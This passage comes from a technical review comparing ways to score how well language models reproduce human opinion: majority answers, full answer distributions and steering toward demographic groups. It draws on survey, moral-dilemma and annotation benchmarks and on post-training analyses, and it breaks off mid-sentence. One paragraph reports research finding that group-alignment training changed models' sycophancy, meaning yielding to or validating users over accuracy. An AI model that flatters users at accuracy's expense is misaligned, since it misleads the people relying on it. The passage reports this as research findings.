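To compare how questions relate to each other for people and for the model, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question. For every pair of questions, they calculated how strongly the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. They did the same for the model's answers, then correlated the two sets of results. A score of 1 means the model's answers show the same pattern of relations between questions as people's answers.

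OpinionGPT matched single questions better than persona prompting did, but it reproduced the pattern of correlations worse, scoring 0.090 against 0.158. With the questions combined into 12 topics, OpinionGPT scored −0.018 and persona prompting 0.240. Both methods did badly, and noise in the survey can't explain the low scores, because two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999.

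OpinionGPT kept one advantage, a smaller typical error in the size of the correlation between two questions (0.638, compared with 0.679 for persona prompting). Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT loses the pattern because it uses a separately trained version for each group, and these versions can diverge. Persona prompting uses one model for all groups.

The test covers only ten overlapping groups, and a larger model might do better. The test also compares group averages, so it can't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. Still, it shows that a good fit on single questions doesn't guarantee a realistic picture of how groups differ.

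### The case for steerability

The best argument for steerability is that no single default can serve groups that disagree. The distance between two groups $a$ and $b$ sets a minimum for the error of any model distribution $M$:

$$d(M,H_a)+d(M,H_b)\ge d(H_a,H_b)$$

For groups that answer 80/20 and 40/60, the average distance is therefore at least 0.20, no matter how well developers train the default. A steerable model has no such minimum, even for groups it matches poorly by default.

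Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering could also deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. The risk depends on who chooses the group. Someone who asks how Democrats and Republicans each see gun control will hear more views than one default answer would contain. The risk is greater if a product guesses the user's group and always answers as that group would. A faithful model would at least show the user that 30% of their group disagrees, while a model that answers 98/2 would show only 2%.

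Training a model to fit a group may also have side effects. Zhao and colleagues tested their group-aligned models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The training changed how readily the models gave in to users or validated them, even though the test questions contained no sign of the group. Sycophancy rose for some groups and fell for others, so the results don't show that group alignment always increases it. A steerability score can therefore improve while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere.

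Caricature is a weaker objection to the criterion itself, because a model that turns a 70/30 split into 98/2 fails at steerability if researchers score the full distribution. But Kambhatla and colleagues caution that evaluating models by demographic group risks essentializing, or treating a social category as if it determined what its members think. If political views explain 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, someone's politics barely help predict their view of banks, even if the model reproduces the group's distribution exactly.

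Steerability also gives no guidance when a user names no group, as in most ordinary requests for advice. The model could ask whose view the user wants, but doing so every time would be tedious. It could infer a group from the conversation, but would have to guess which of the user's many groups matters. A religious 25-year-old Democrat belongs to at least three groups, whose majority answers may conflict. Surveys often include too few people with a given combination of attributes to estimate their majority answer, which is why SimBench names only one attribute at a time. Developers therefore still have to choose a default by some other criterion.

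## Cases in which the ranking changes with the criterion

A model can have a poor default and still steer well, or the reverse, so each criterion may put a different model first. Suppose again that the public consists of two equally large groups, of which 80% and 40% answer yes, so that 60% of the whole public says yes. Three invented models answer the question:

- **Model A** always says yes.
- **Model B** says yes 48% of the time, whatever the prompt.
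- **Model C** says yes 10% of the time by default, 78% when asked to answer as the first group and 42% when asked to answer as the second.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer by default | Yes | No | No |
| Distance of the default from the public | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Mean distance from the two groups when steered | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All distances are total variation. Model A ranks first on matching the majority answer, B on matching the distribution of answers, and C on steerability. C ranks last on matching the distribution, so anyone who chose a model by its default distribution would reject the one that steers almost perfectly. B ranks second on steerability, but not because it steers, since a fixed answer can already reach a distance of 0.20.

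B gets the majority answer wrong by a very small margin. If it said yes 52% of the time, it would tie with A on the majority answer and still have the best default distribution. In general, if a share $p$ of people give the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that favours the other answer is more than $p-0.5$ away from the public. A model that favours the majority answer is at most $1-p$ or $p-0.5$ away, whichever is larger. So the second model can be further away than the first only if $p$ is below 75%. Over many questions, the two criteria can disagree even when people mostly agree, because one model may narrowly favour the minority answer on several questions while another strongly favours it on only one.

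### Three models on the World Values Survey

*Speak vs. Know* provides a real case, in which three openly available models answered as people from 66 countries and regions. The study scored them on soft accuracy, which depends only on the top answer, and on alignment with the full distribution.

| Model | Soft accuracy, log-probabilities | Alignment, log-probabilities | Soft accuracy, written percentages | Alignment, written percentages |
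|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.809 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.865 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.748 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.843 |

When measured with log-probabilities, Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.051 higher than OLMo-3.1-32B on soft accuracy but 0.014 lower on alignment, probably because Qwen concentrates its probability much more. When the prompt named no country, the average entropy of Qwen's log-probability distributions was 17% of the maximum, compared with 42% for OLMo and 77% for the human answers. Qwen's top answers are closer to the majority answers, but it assigns too little probability to other answers.

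This reversal comes from comparing two columns of results, but the study is about the difference between the two ways of getting answers, and it gives no confidence intervals for these scores. The 66 countries are not 66 independent tests, because the models answered the same questions for each. A gap of 0.014 could well be noise, so it is safer to conclude that Qwen's lead over OLMo disappears on alignment than that OLMo is better.

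When the models write their answers as percentages, both scores rank Qwen first, Llama second and OLMo third. Switching from log-probabilities to written percentages moves Qwen from last to first on alignment. In this comparison, the method of obtaining answers affected the ranking at least as much as the criterion did.

For Llama, written percentages give better alignment scores, but log-probabilities give better soft accuracy. For the other two models, written percentages are better on both, though the study treats the two methods as comparable on soft accuracy.

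Two measures of distributional fit can rank models differently. The study's results for six models on NYT Book Opinions imply that, with log-probabilities, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was second by total variation but fifth by Wasserstein distance, while GPT-4o went from third to first. However, the top five models were within about 0.03 of each other by Wasserstein distance, so their order on that measure may not be meaningful.

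### Base and tuned models on US opinion

Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on OpinionQA, models OpenAI had tuned with human feedback represented the US public less well than base models did. For example, text-davinci-003 did worse than the older base model davinci, even though the tuning was meant to make models better aligned with people.

The models generally matched the public poorly. All 60 demographic groups in the data were closer to the public's distribution of answers than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

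The model text-davinci-003 expresses more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, so it would count as a good match for Democrats if only majority answers were compared. If 90% of Democrats approved of Biden, a model at 99% would differ from Democrats by only 9 points but from an evenly divided public by 49.

The base and tuned models differed in which groups they matched, as well as in how concentrated their answers were. The base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and had high incomes, although a tuned model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models. If a model's answers move towards one part of the public, they can become less representative of the whole even if they stay equally varied.

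The steering results were more favourable to tuning. When the prompt named the group, the fit of text-davinci-002, another tuned model, varied less between groups than any other model's. This doesn't show that it matched the groups best.

There are two reasons for caution about the reversal:

- Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with the majority views of political groups on contentious topics. They didn't rank all nine models by how often they gave the whole public's majority answer, so we don't know whether the tuned models would have won.
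- They measured the answers with log-probabilities, which Meister and colleagues later found to understate how well models can describe opinions. Written percentages might have narrowed the gap between tuned and base models, or even closed it.

The main finding is unlikely to be due to the prompt's wording, since Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and a different order of options.

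### The Moral Machine: right direction, exaggerated strength

Moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. In one scenario from the Moral Machine, a self-driving car whose brakes have failed can continue ahead and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

Researchers summarise the choices with the average marginal component effect. This is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies in the scenarios. When young and old people face each other and a share $p$ of the choices spare the young, the effect of age is

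$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

If people spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25% of the time, the effect is the difference, 0.50. A model that always spares the young has an effect of 1. The two effects have the same sign, so the model agrees with the majority, but its share is 25 percentage points above the human share. The gap between two effects is always twice the gap between the shares.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) generated 50,000 scenarios and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. He also collected GPT-4's answers to 10,000 of them. He then compared the effects of nine attributes on the models' answers with those from the original worldwide experiment.

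Like people, the models mostly chose to have a self-driving car spare humans over pets and the larger group over the smaller. But GPT-4 showed both preferences more strongly than people did, along with a stronger preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians. People slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and women over men, and every model except Llama 2 showed these preferences much more strongly. Takemoto concludes that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people do.

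Takemoto reports this gap between direction and strength, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the large differences. If about a sixth of GPT-4's 10,000 scenarios tested each main attribute, the 95% margin of error for an effect is at most about 0.05.

Some of the models' preferences were the opposite of human preferences. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people and people of lower social status. Llama 2 slightly favoured men over women and lawbreakers over the law-abiding. Every model except Llama 2 mildly preferred to spare less fit people over athletes.

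A reversed preference may reflect a misunderstanding. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller group, it often replied, incorrectly, that fewer people would die. The results also leave out unclear answers and refusals. Llama 2 gave a usable answer in only about 80% of the scenarios, and Takemoto omitted a larger version because it gave almost none.

To rank the models, Takemoto computed the Euclidean distance between each model's nine effects and the human ones. If $e_k$ is the effect of attribute $k$,

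$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(e_k^{\text{model}}-e_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people by Euclidean distance, and PaLM 2 was furthest away. This score does not distinguish an exaggerated preference from a reversed one. Suppose people split 60/40 in favour of the young, which is an effect of 0.2. A model that splits 80/20 has an effect of 0.6, and one that splits 45/55 has an effect of −0.1. The second model is closer to people, at a distance of 0.3 against 0.4, although its majority choice is the opposite of theirs.

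Newer models show both kinds of error. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) covered several model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Many of the models agreed with people about saving more lives and sparing humans over animals. Some exaggerated human preferences, with effects that differed from the human ones by more than about 0.3, which corresponds to about 15 percentage points, and others had reversed priorities.

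*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the Euclidean distance, based on 10,000 scenarios for most models and 5,000 for those that reason before answering. A model whose distance shrinks may have corrected a reversed preference or only weakened an exaggerated one. Researchers need to report the nine effects separately to show which happened.

Even a perfect match on all nine effects wouldn't show that a model reproduces human disagreement, because each effect is an average over many scenarios. For example, a model might always save the larger group, and always save the younger one when the groups are equal in size. Its average preference for the young could match people's even though it always gives the same answer to a given scenario. To test distribution-matching properly, researchers would have to compare how often people and the model choose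 each option in each scenario.

### Rankings in the Learning With Disagreements competitions

The fullest comparison of majority-matching and distribution-matching comes from the second Learning With Disagreements competition, which scored dozens of systems on both criteria (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*). Thirty teams built systems to judge whether tweets and chatbot conversations were hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive. Most teams trained variants of BERT on examples labelled by several annotators, so the results apply to classifiers, not to the values a chatbot expresses.

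The organisers scored the systems in two ways. F1 measured how well their top answers matched the annotators' majority labels. Cross-entropy, the log score described earlier, measured how well their probabilities matched the share of annotators who chose each label, and lower scores were better. The main leaderboard used cross-entropy because the organisers thought it suited subjective tasks better.

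The two overall rankings were similar, as Leonardelli and colleagues note. The same seven teams took the first seven places on both. The top two, Duxy and chencheng498, swapped places, while king001 fell from third on cross-entropy to seventh on F1. The organisers also list both scores for the same submission on each dataset. The rank correlations between the scores, calculated from those lists without the organisers' baseline, are:

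| Dataset | What the systems had to detect | Teams | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration | 25 | 0.87 |
| MD-Agreement | Offensive tweets | 25 | 0.79 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse of chatbots | 23 | 0.78 |
| ArMIS | Sexism in Arabic tweets | 23 | 0.71 |

Good systems tended to do well on both F1 and cross-entropy. This is not very surprising, because the systems ranged from very weak to very strong, and one that can barely interpret the tweets will do badly on any measure. The choice of criterion matters more when systems are of similar quality, and on items that divided the annotators, where the organisers found only a weak correlation between F1 and cross-entropy.

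The largest reversal was on ArMIS. Sana and Lon-eå tied for first place on F1 with 84.8 but tied for 14th on cross-entropy with 0.666. PALI and Colain had the best cross-entropy, 0.469, but the same submissions ranked eighth and ninth on F1, with 83.2 and 82.1.

The ranks make both the F1 victory and the size of the reversal look clearer than they are. ArMIS contains 943 tweets, so even if the organisers had used all of them for testing, an F1 of 84.8 would have a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The first nine teams were within 3 points of each other. Sana and Lon-eå also had identical scores, and Sana Al-Azzawi co-wrote Lon-eå's paper, so the two entries may be the same system.

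The difference in cross-entropy is much larger. The scores appear to use natural logarithms, so giving both labels a probability of 50% would score 0.693. Sana and Lon-eå scored 0.666, barely better than that, although their top answers were among the best. Their probabilities may have been too close to 50%, or they may have been confident and sometimes badly wrong, and cross-entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

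On HS-Brexit, the organisers' baseline and the team Nitrogen_pump tied on majority-matching (F1), but the baseline was far worse on distribution-matching (cross-entropy). The baseline put all its probability on the most common label for every tweet. Both had an F1 of 84.232, presumably because Nitrogen_pump's top answer was also the same for every tweet. Nitrogen_pump's cross-entropy was 0.391, against 2.715 for the baseline.

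The organisers attribute some of the other changes in ranking to training. UMUTeam, which did not train on the annotators' disagreement, came 13th on F1 and 18th on cross-entropy. However, this is only one team, and its system differed from the others in many ways, so its lower rank on cross-entropy may have another cause.

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, tested the effect of training more directly. They trained the same model, RoBERTa-large, on hate speech data with either majority labels or soft labels, using five random starting points for each. Soft labels slightly improved distributional fit but hardly changed F1. The two versions therefore differ on distribution-matching and are about equal on majority-matching, so the ranking doesn't reverse.

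The soft labels in that experiment only approximated the annotators' vote shares. Because each post had so few votes, Khurana and colleagues used a formula that turned a 2–1 vote into 73/27 and a unanimous vote of three into 95/5. Even after training on these labels, the model remained fairly confident on many posts that had divided the annotators.

### From individual predictions to the full distribution

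The third edition of the competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped F1, so the hard and soft rankings can no longer be compared. It also dropped cross-entropy, citing earlier work that found it counterintuitive. It scored unordered labels with the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance when each item has a single set of shares, and ordered labels with the Wasserstein distance.

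In one task, systems instead predicted the full distribution of labels for each item. In the other, they predicted which label a particular annotator had chosen. The second task resembles steerability, except that the target is a single person rather than a demographic group. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference, so they test values less directly than the 2023 datasets did.

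Several teams used their predictions of individual annotators' labels, the second task, to predict the distribution of labels, the first. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of each annotator's past labels and had it predict that annotator's next ones. They then combined these predictions into distributions that were competitive with those of other systems.

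There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the public, the group's answer distribution is $H_g$, and the model's distribution when steered towards it is $M_g$. If $d$ is total variation,

$$d\Big(\sum_g w_gM_g,\ \sum_g w_gH_g\Big)\le\sum_g w_g\,d(M_g,H_g)$$

The combined distribution can't be further from the public's than the steered answers are, on average, from their groups', because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The default of Model C from the start of this section is 50 points off, but its steered answers of 78% and 42% average to exactly 60%, the public's figure. A researcher who knew the size of each group could therefore get the public's distribution from the model with the worst default.

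A system that predicts every annotator's label correctly also predicts the distribution of labels correctly, but the reverse doesn't hold. If two of four annotators call a reply ironic, a system can predict the 50/50 split and still be wrong about all four.

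## How post-training moves a model on each criterion

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models represented the US public less well than its base models did, yet tuned models have all the best scores on SimBench. Post-training makes a model better at following instructions, including instructions to describe other people's answers. It can also make the model favour one answer much more strongly than people do.

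### Why preference training sharpens answers

RLHF balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model's answer distribution, $\pi$ for the trained model's, and $r(y)$ for the reward for answer $y$. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

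$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k\pi_0(k)\,e^{r(k)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

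Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. The trained model's odds of answering A are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times1.5^{1/\beta}$$

| Penalty weight | Trained answers, from an even start | Trained answers, from a 60/40 start |
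|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 69/31 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 77/23 |
| 0.2 | 88/12 | 92/8 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 99/1 |

If the starting model gives every answer equal probability and the weight is 1, the trained model matches the raters exactly. But at any weight, a model that already matches the raters before training ends up favouring the popular answer more than they do, because the reward further raises that answer's probability.

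A low penalty can still help with majority-matching. Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of only 10%. A penalty weight of 1 raises this to 14%, so A is still not the model's most likely answer. A weight of 0.1 raises it to 87%, which makes A the most likely answer and also brings the distribution closer to 60/40.

Steerability can suffer if the reward ignores the group in the prompt. Suppose the starting model correctly answers 80/20 for one group and 40/60 for another, and the reward gap stays at 0.405 whichever group the prompt names. With a weight of 0.1, the trained model answers A 99.6% of the time for the first group and 97.5% for the second. The difference between the groups shrinks from 40 points to about 2. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so developers could prevent this by having raters judge answers to requests that name a group.

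DPO has the same optimum but trains on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. Raters also judge how good a response is, so someone who would answer yes in a survey might still prefer a chatbot that explains both sides.

### Base and tuned models on SimBench

Sharpening should do the most good where people agree. Take a model that starts with a flat guess on a yes-or-no question and ends up always giving the majority answer. On a 95/5 question, its total variation distance from the public falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but on a 60/40 question it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The model breaks even when 75% of people agree, which corresponds to a normalised entropy of 0.81. (Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its maximum for the number of options.)

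Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped SimBench's questions by the entropy of the human answers and calculated how much tuning changed the score in each group. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank almost linearly as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.942, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better.

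For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76/24. This split is very close to the break-even point in the example, but that may be a coincidence, since many SimBench questions have more than two options and the tuned models didn't collapse completely.

Hu and colleagues used the elicitation method that suited each type of model. They read the base models' answers from their token probabilities and had the tuned models write percentages. When they read token probabilities from tuned models, the scores were much lower, often far below zero, so using token probabilities for both types would probably have made tuning look harmful on average. The published comparison shows what each model can do with a suitable prompt, but it can't isolate the effect of training.

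Hu and colleagues attribute the losses on divided questions to the training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to something that occurs in the data, so the model has to cover the range of answers. Preference training penalises it much less for leaving out answers that some people prefer. This explanation is plausible, but flat answers can also score well on divided questions, as they did for Mongolia in *Speak vs. Know*. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.21 overall, barely better than flat guessing, so its good results on divided questions may not reflect much knowledge of human disagreement.

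To separate the benefits of tuning from its costs, Hu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here that variable was the entropy of the model's answers. They fitted two regressions, controlling for human entropy, model family and dataset:

- Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of the model's answers by 0.11. Higher entropy went with better scores, so this cost the model 1.74 points.
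- With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following.

The net gain was 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues call the analysis causal, but the 6.46 points include any benefit from switching to written percentages. The entropy penalty also applies to those percentages, which tend to be much flatter than the distribution of a tuned model's own answers. The penalty could be considerably larger in a test of those answers.

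The scores for OLMo-2, an openly available model family, show that preference training does not always lower the overall score. Its developers released versions from several training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the next is DPO.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
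| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

All three models scored lower after SFT, but the elicitation method also changed at that stage. DPO then raised the scores of the two larger models, with the same elicitation method before and after, since both models wrote percentages each time. These scores are averages over all questions, so DPO may still have made the larger models worse on questions where opinion is divided.

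### Training on known mixtures of opinion

SimBench compares finished models, whose training data differed in many ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They did the same for pairs of groups defined by education and religion.

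Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went through five training paths. One path used only SFT, and the other four added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

To score a model, Liu and colleagues counted how often its most likely answer was each group's majority answer:

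$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A model amplifies the majority opinion if it sides with the majority on a larger share of questions than the majority's share of the training answers. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers that sides with Democrats on 85% of questions amplifies the majority opinion by 15 points.

The table gives each path's average amplification across the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the study's results. The highest possible average is 25 points. Covered questions appeared in the training data in other wording, while uncovered ones didn't appear at all. Confidence is one minus normalised entropy, so it is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option.

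| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after balanced training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

Amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path on covered questions, but in only two on uncovered questions. On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the larger opinion, but usually by less than expected from its share of the training data.

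This doesn't show that all five paths distort the mixture, because the score counts only the most likely answer. Suppose a model trained on a 70/30 mixture gives the two answers in those proportions on every question. Its most likely answer is always the larger group's, so it scores 1.00, an amplification of 30 points. It would still satisfy distribution-matching perfectly if the target is the training mixture.

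Liu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score from full distributions. If $d$ is the average Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two groups' real answer distributions,

$$\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{dist}}=\frac12+\frac{d(M,H_2)-d(M,H_1)}{2\,d(H_1,H_2)}$$

Amplification on covered questions was smaller on this score for all five paths, but it remained. It fell most for SFT, which had left the models least confident.

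Even the second score can indicate amplification when a model reproduces its training data exactly. Suppose the groups really answer 55/45 and 45/55, but the training examples contain only each group's majority answer. A model that learns the 70/30 mixture is then more one-sided than either group and again scores 1.00. Comparing the model's probabilities directly with the training proportions would show whether training had amplified anything.

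Judging by their confidence figures, the models remained undecided on many questions after SFT on a balanced mixture. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO produced the least amplification but the most collapsed answers. The models became nearly certain of each answer, though their agreement scores usually stayed close to 0.5. A model can get such a score by firmly choosing the Democratic answer on half of the questions and the Republican answer on the rest.

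GRPO's results also show that the formula for the optimum doesn't always predict what training produces. Liu and colleagues set GRPO's penalty weight to zero, so by the formula, the model should always give the larger group's answer after enough training. Yet the two paths ending in GRPO amplified least. Their explanation is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's own answers, so it has little to learn from when the model already gives nearly the same answer every time, as it does after DPO.

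Having the models reason before answering kept the agreement scores close to the training mixture, so amplification mostly disappeared. But confidence in the final answer stayed near 1. Users could still see some variety if the model's reasoning led to different conclusions on different attempts.

For Llama-3.1-8B and the party questions, a second round of SFT could undo a preference that the model had already learned. Any starting model could be brought back to equal agreement using a mixture between 40/60 and 60/40. DPO on a balanced mixture left models close to where they started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to equal agreement.

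### Training on the full spread

Developers can also train a model directly to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on OpinionQA with a cross-entropy loss. Each question's target was the full set of shares rather than one correct answer.

Fine-tuning reduced the mean Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Temperature can't reorder the options, so the extra gain suggests that the model also learned something about which answers people prefer.

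Distribution-matching therefore improved, although Jo tested only one small model. The model did worse on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*. Training reduced its average total variation distance from the answers of 100 respondents by 7 points, but the distance was still 0.67. Jo also reports that this training made the model lose its creative abilities, which would not have shown up in a test of survey answers alone.

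Spectrum Tuning, which Taylor Sorensen and others proposed in 2025, applies a similar idea to a much wider range of tasks. Its training data come from more than 40 sources and include differing human preferences and numbers drawn from known distributions. On datasets not used in training, it often improved both distribution-matching and steerability over pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The prompts steered the model with information and examples, which tests steerability more broadly than naming a demographic group does.

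Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It scored 8.54 on SimBench, against 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the instruction-tuned one. Centaur did better as human disagreement grew, while the instruction-tuned model did worse. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter equivalent, scored 14.50, against −0.15 for the instruction-tuned model of that size. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of training, since they seem to help on different questions.

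### Correcting answers without retraining

Kambhatla and colleagues correct a model's answers with a regression that handles each option separately, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Across 15 models, three surveys and several ways of asking, the regression improved distributional fit in 94.8% of settings. The average gain was 16.3, apparently in points on the 100-point alignment scale. One to ten questions with known human answers were usually enough to fit the regression. Alignment tended to improve for groups that the models had matched poorly, but it could fall for groups they had matched well. For example, average alignment rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

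The correction doesn't necessarily help with majority-matching. If the regression always maps larger shares to larger corrected shares, the options stay in the same order, so a wrong top answer stays wrong.

The correction may also have removed the top answer in some cases. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large started with alignment scores of 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8. After correction, all three scored 80.3. Their scores for high, middle and low earners were also identical, at 82.2, 80.2 and 82.4. Most likely, the regression predicted the same share for every option regardless of the model's answer. Distributional fit then improves, but the corrected answers have no majority and can't change when a group is named.

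Dynamic Moral Profiling changes only the prompt. Russo, Röttger and colleagues developed it in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a collection of dilemmas from Reddit. They extracted the values that commenters mentioned when explaining their verdicts and grouped them into 60 categories, such as honesty and autonomy. For each topic, they estimated how often commenters invoked each value.

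When the model judges a dilemma, the method samples a few values according to these frequencies and puts them in the prompt with weights. It does this once for every human verdict, so one answer might weigh honesty most heavily and the next autonomy. The share of "acceptable" verdicts across these answers is the model's distribution.

The average gap to the human share fell from 22 percentage points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement in alignment. The 22-point baseline came from a panel of different models, which had done better than any single model or demographic persona. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

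A coin flip would also do well on those dilemmas. If the share of people who agree is spread evenly between 50 and 60%, a coin flip would be off by only about 5 points on average. But it would be off by about 25 points over the whole dataset, so random verdicts can't explain the overall gap of 8 points. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that the specific values matter and that varying the prompt isn't enough.

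The 64.3% may be too optimistic for new dilemmas, because Russo and colleagues took the value frequencies from comments on the same dataset they used for testing. The result is also an improvement only in distribution-matching, since they scored the share of each verdict, not whether the model's most common verdict was the majority one. The profiles describe what people in general care about on a given topic, so the test doesn't show whether a model could answer as a particular group.

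## Using the level of human agreement to choose the score

On SimBench, instruction tuning raised models' scores where people mostly agree and lowered them where people are divided. A model's average therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind a benchmark contains. One way to deal with this is to score the majority answer where people largely agree and the spread of answers where they don't. If $c(x)$ is the consensus level on question $x$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, such as 80%, the rule is

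$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{majority-matching} & \text{if } c(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{distribution-matching} & \text{if } c(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

For example, nearly everyone thinks a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, so a model passes if it gives that answer. People are divided on whether to help a terminally ill parent die, so the model's answers should be divided in similar proportions. This rule resembles the distinction Sorensen and colleagues draw between correct and reasonable answers.

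### Google's STAR test

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study by researchers mostly at Google, applies both criteria to everyday advice. The researchers built its test, STAR, from 155 statements in psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each statement as advice and had Gemini 3 write 16 scenarios for it. In each scenario, a user asks whether to take an action that fits the statement or one that contradicts it.

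Three people checked each scenario, and one objection was enough to remove it, which left 2,262. (The abstract's figure of 23,000 scenarios is actually the number of annotations.) The checkers seem to have paid attention, since the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87% when the researchers deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements.

Ten other people then chose the better action in each scenario. They could also answer "about the same", which counted as half a vote for each action. Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers prompted the models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, because they otherwise tended to present both as possible. Gemini 3 Flash identified the action that each reply recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' on all 100 replies they checked.

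Write $h(s)$ for the share of people who chose the action that shows the trait in scenario $s$, and $m(s)$ for the model's share. The study defines directional alignment as

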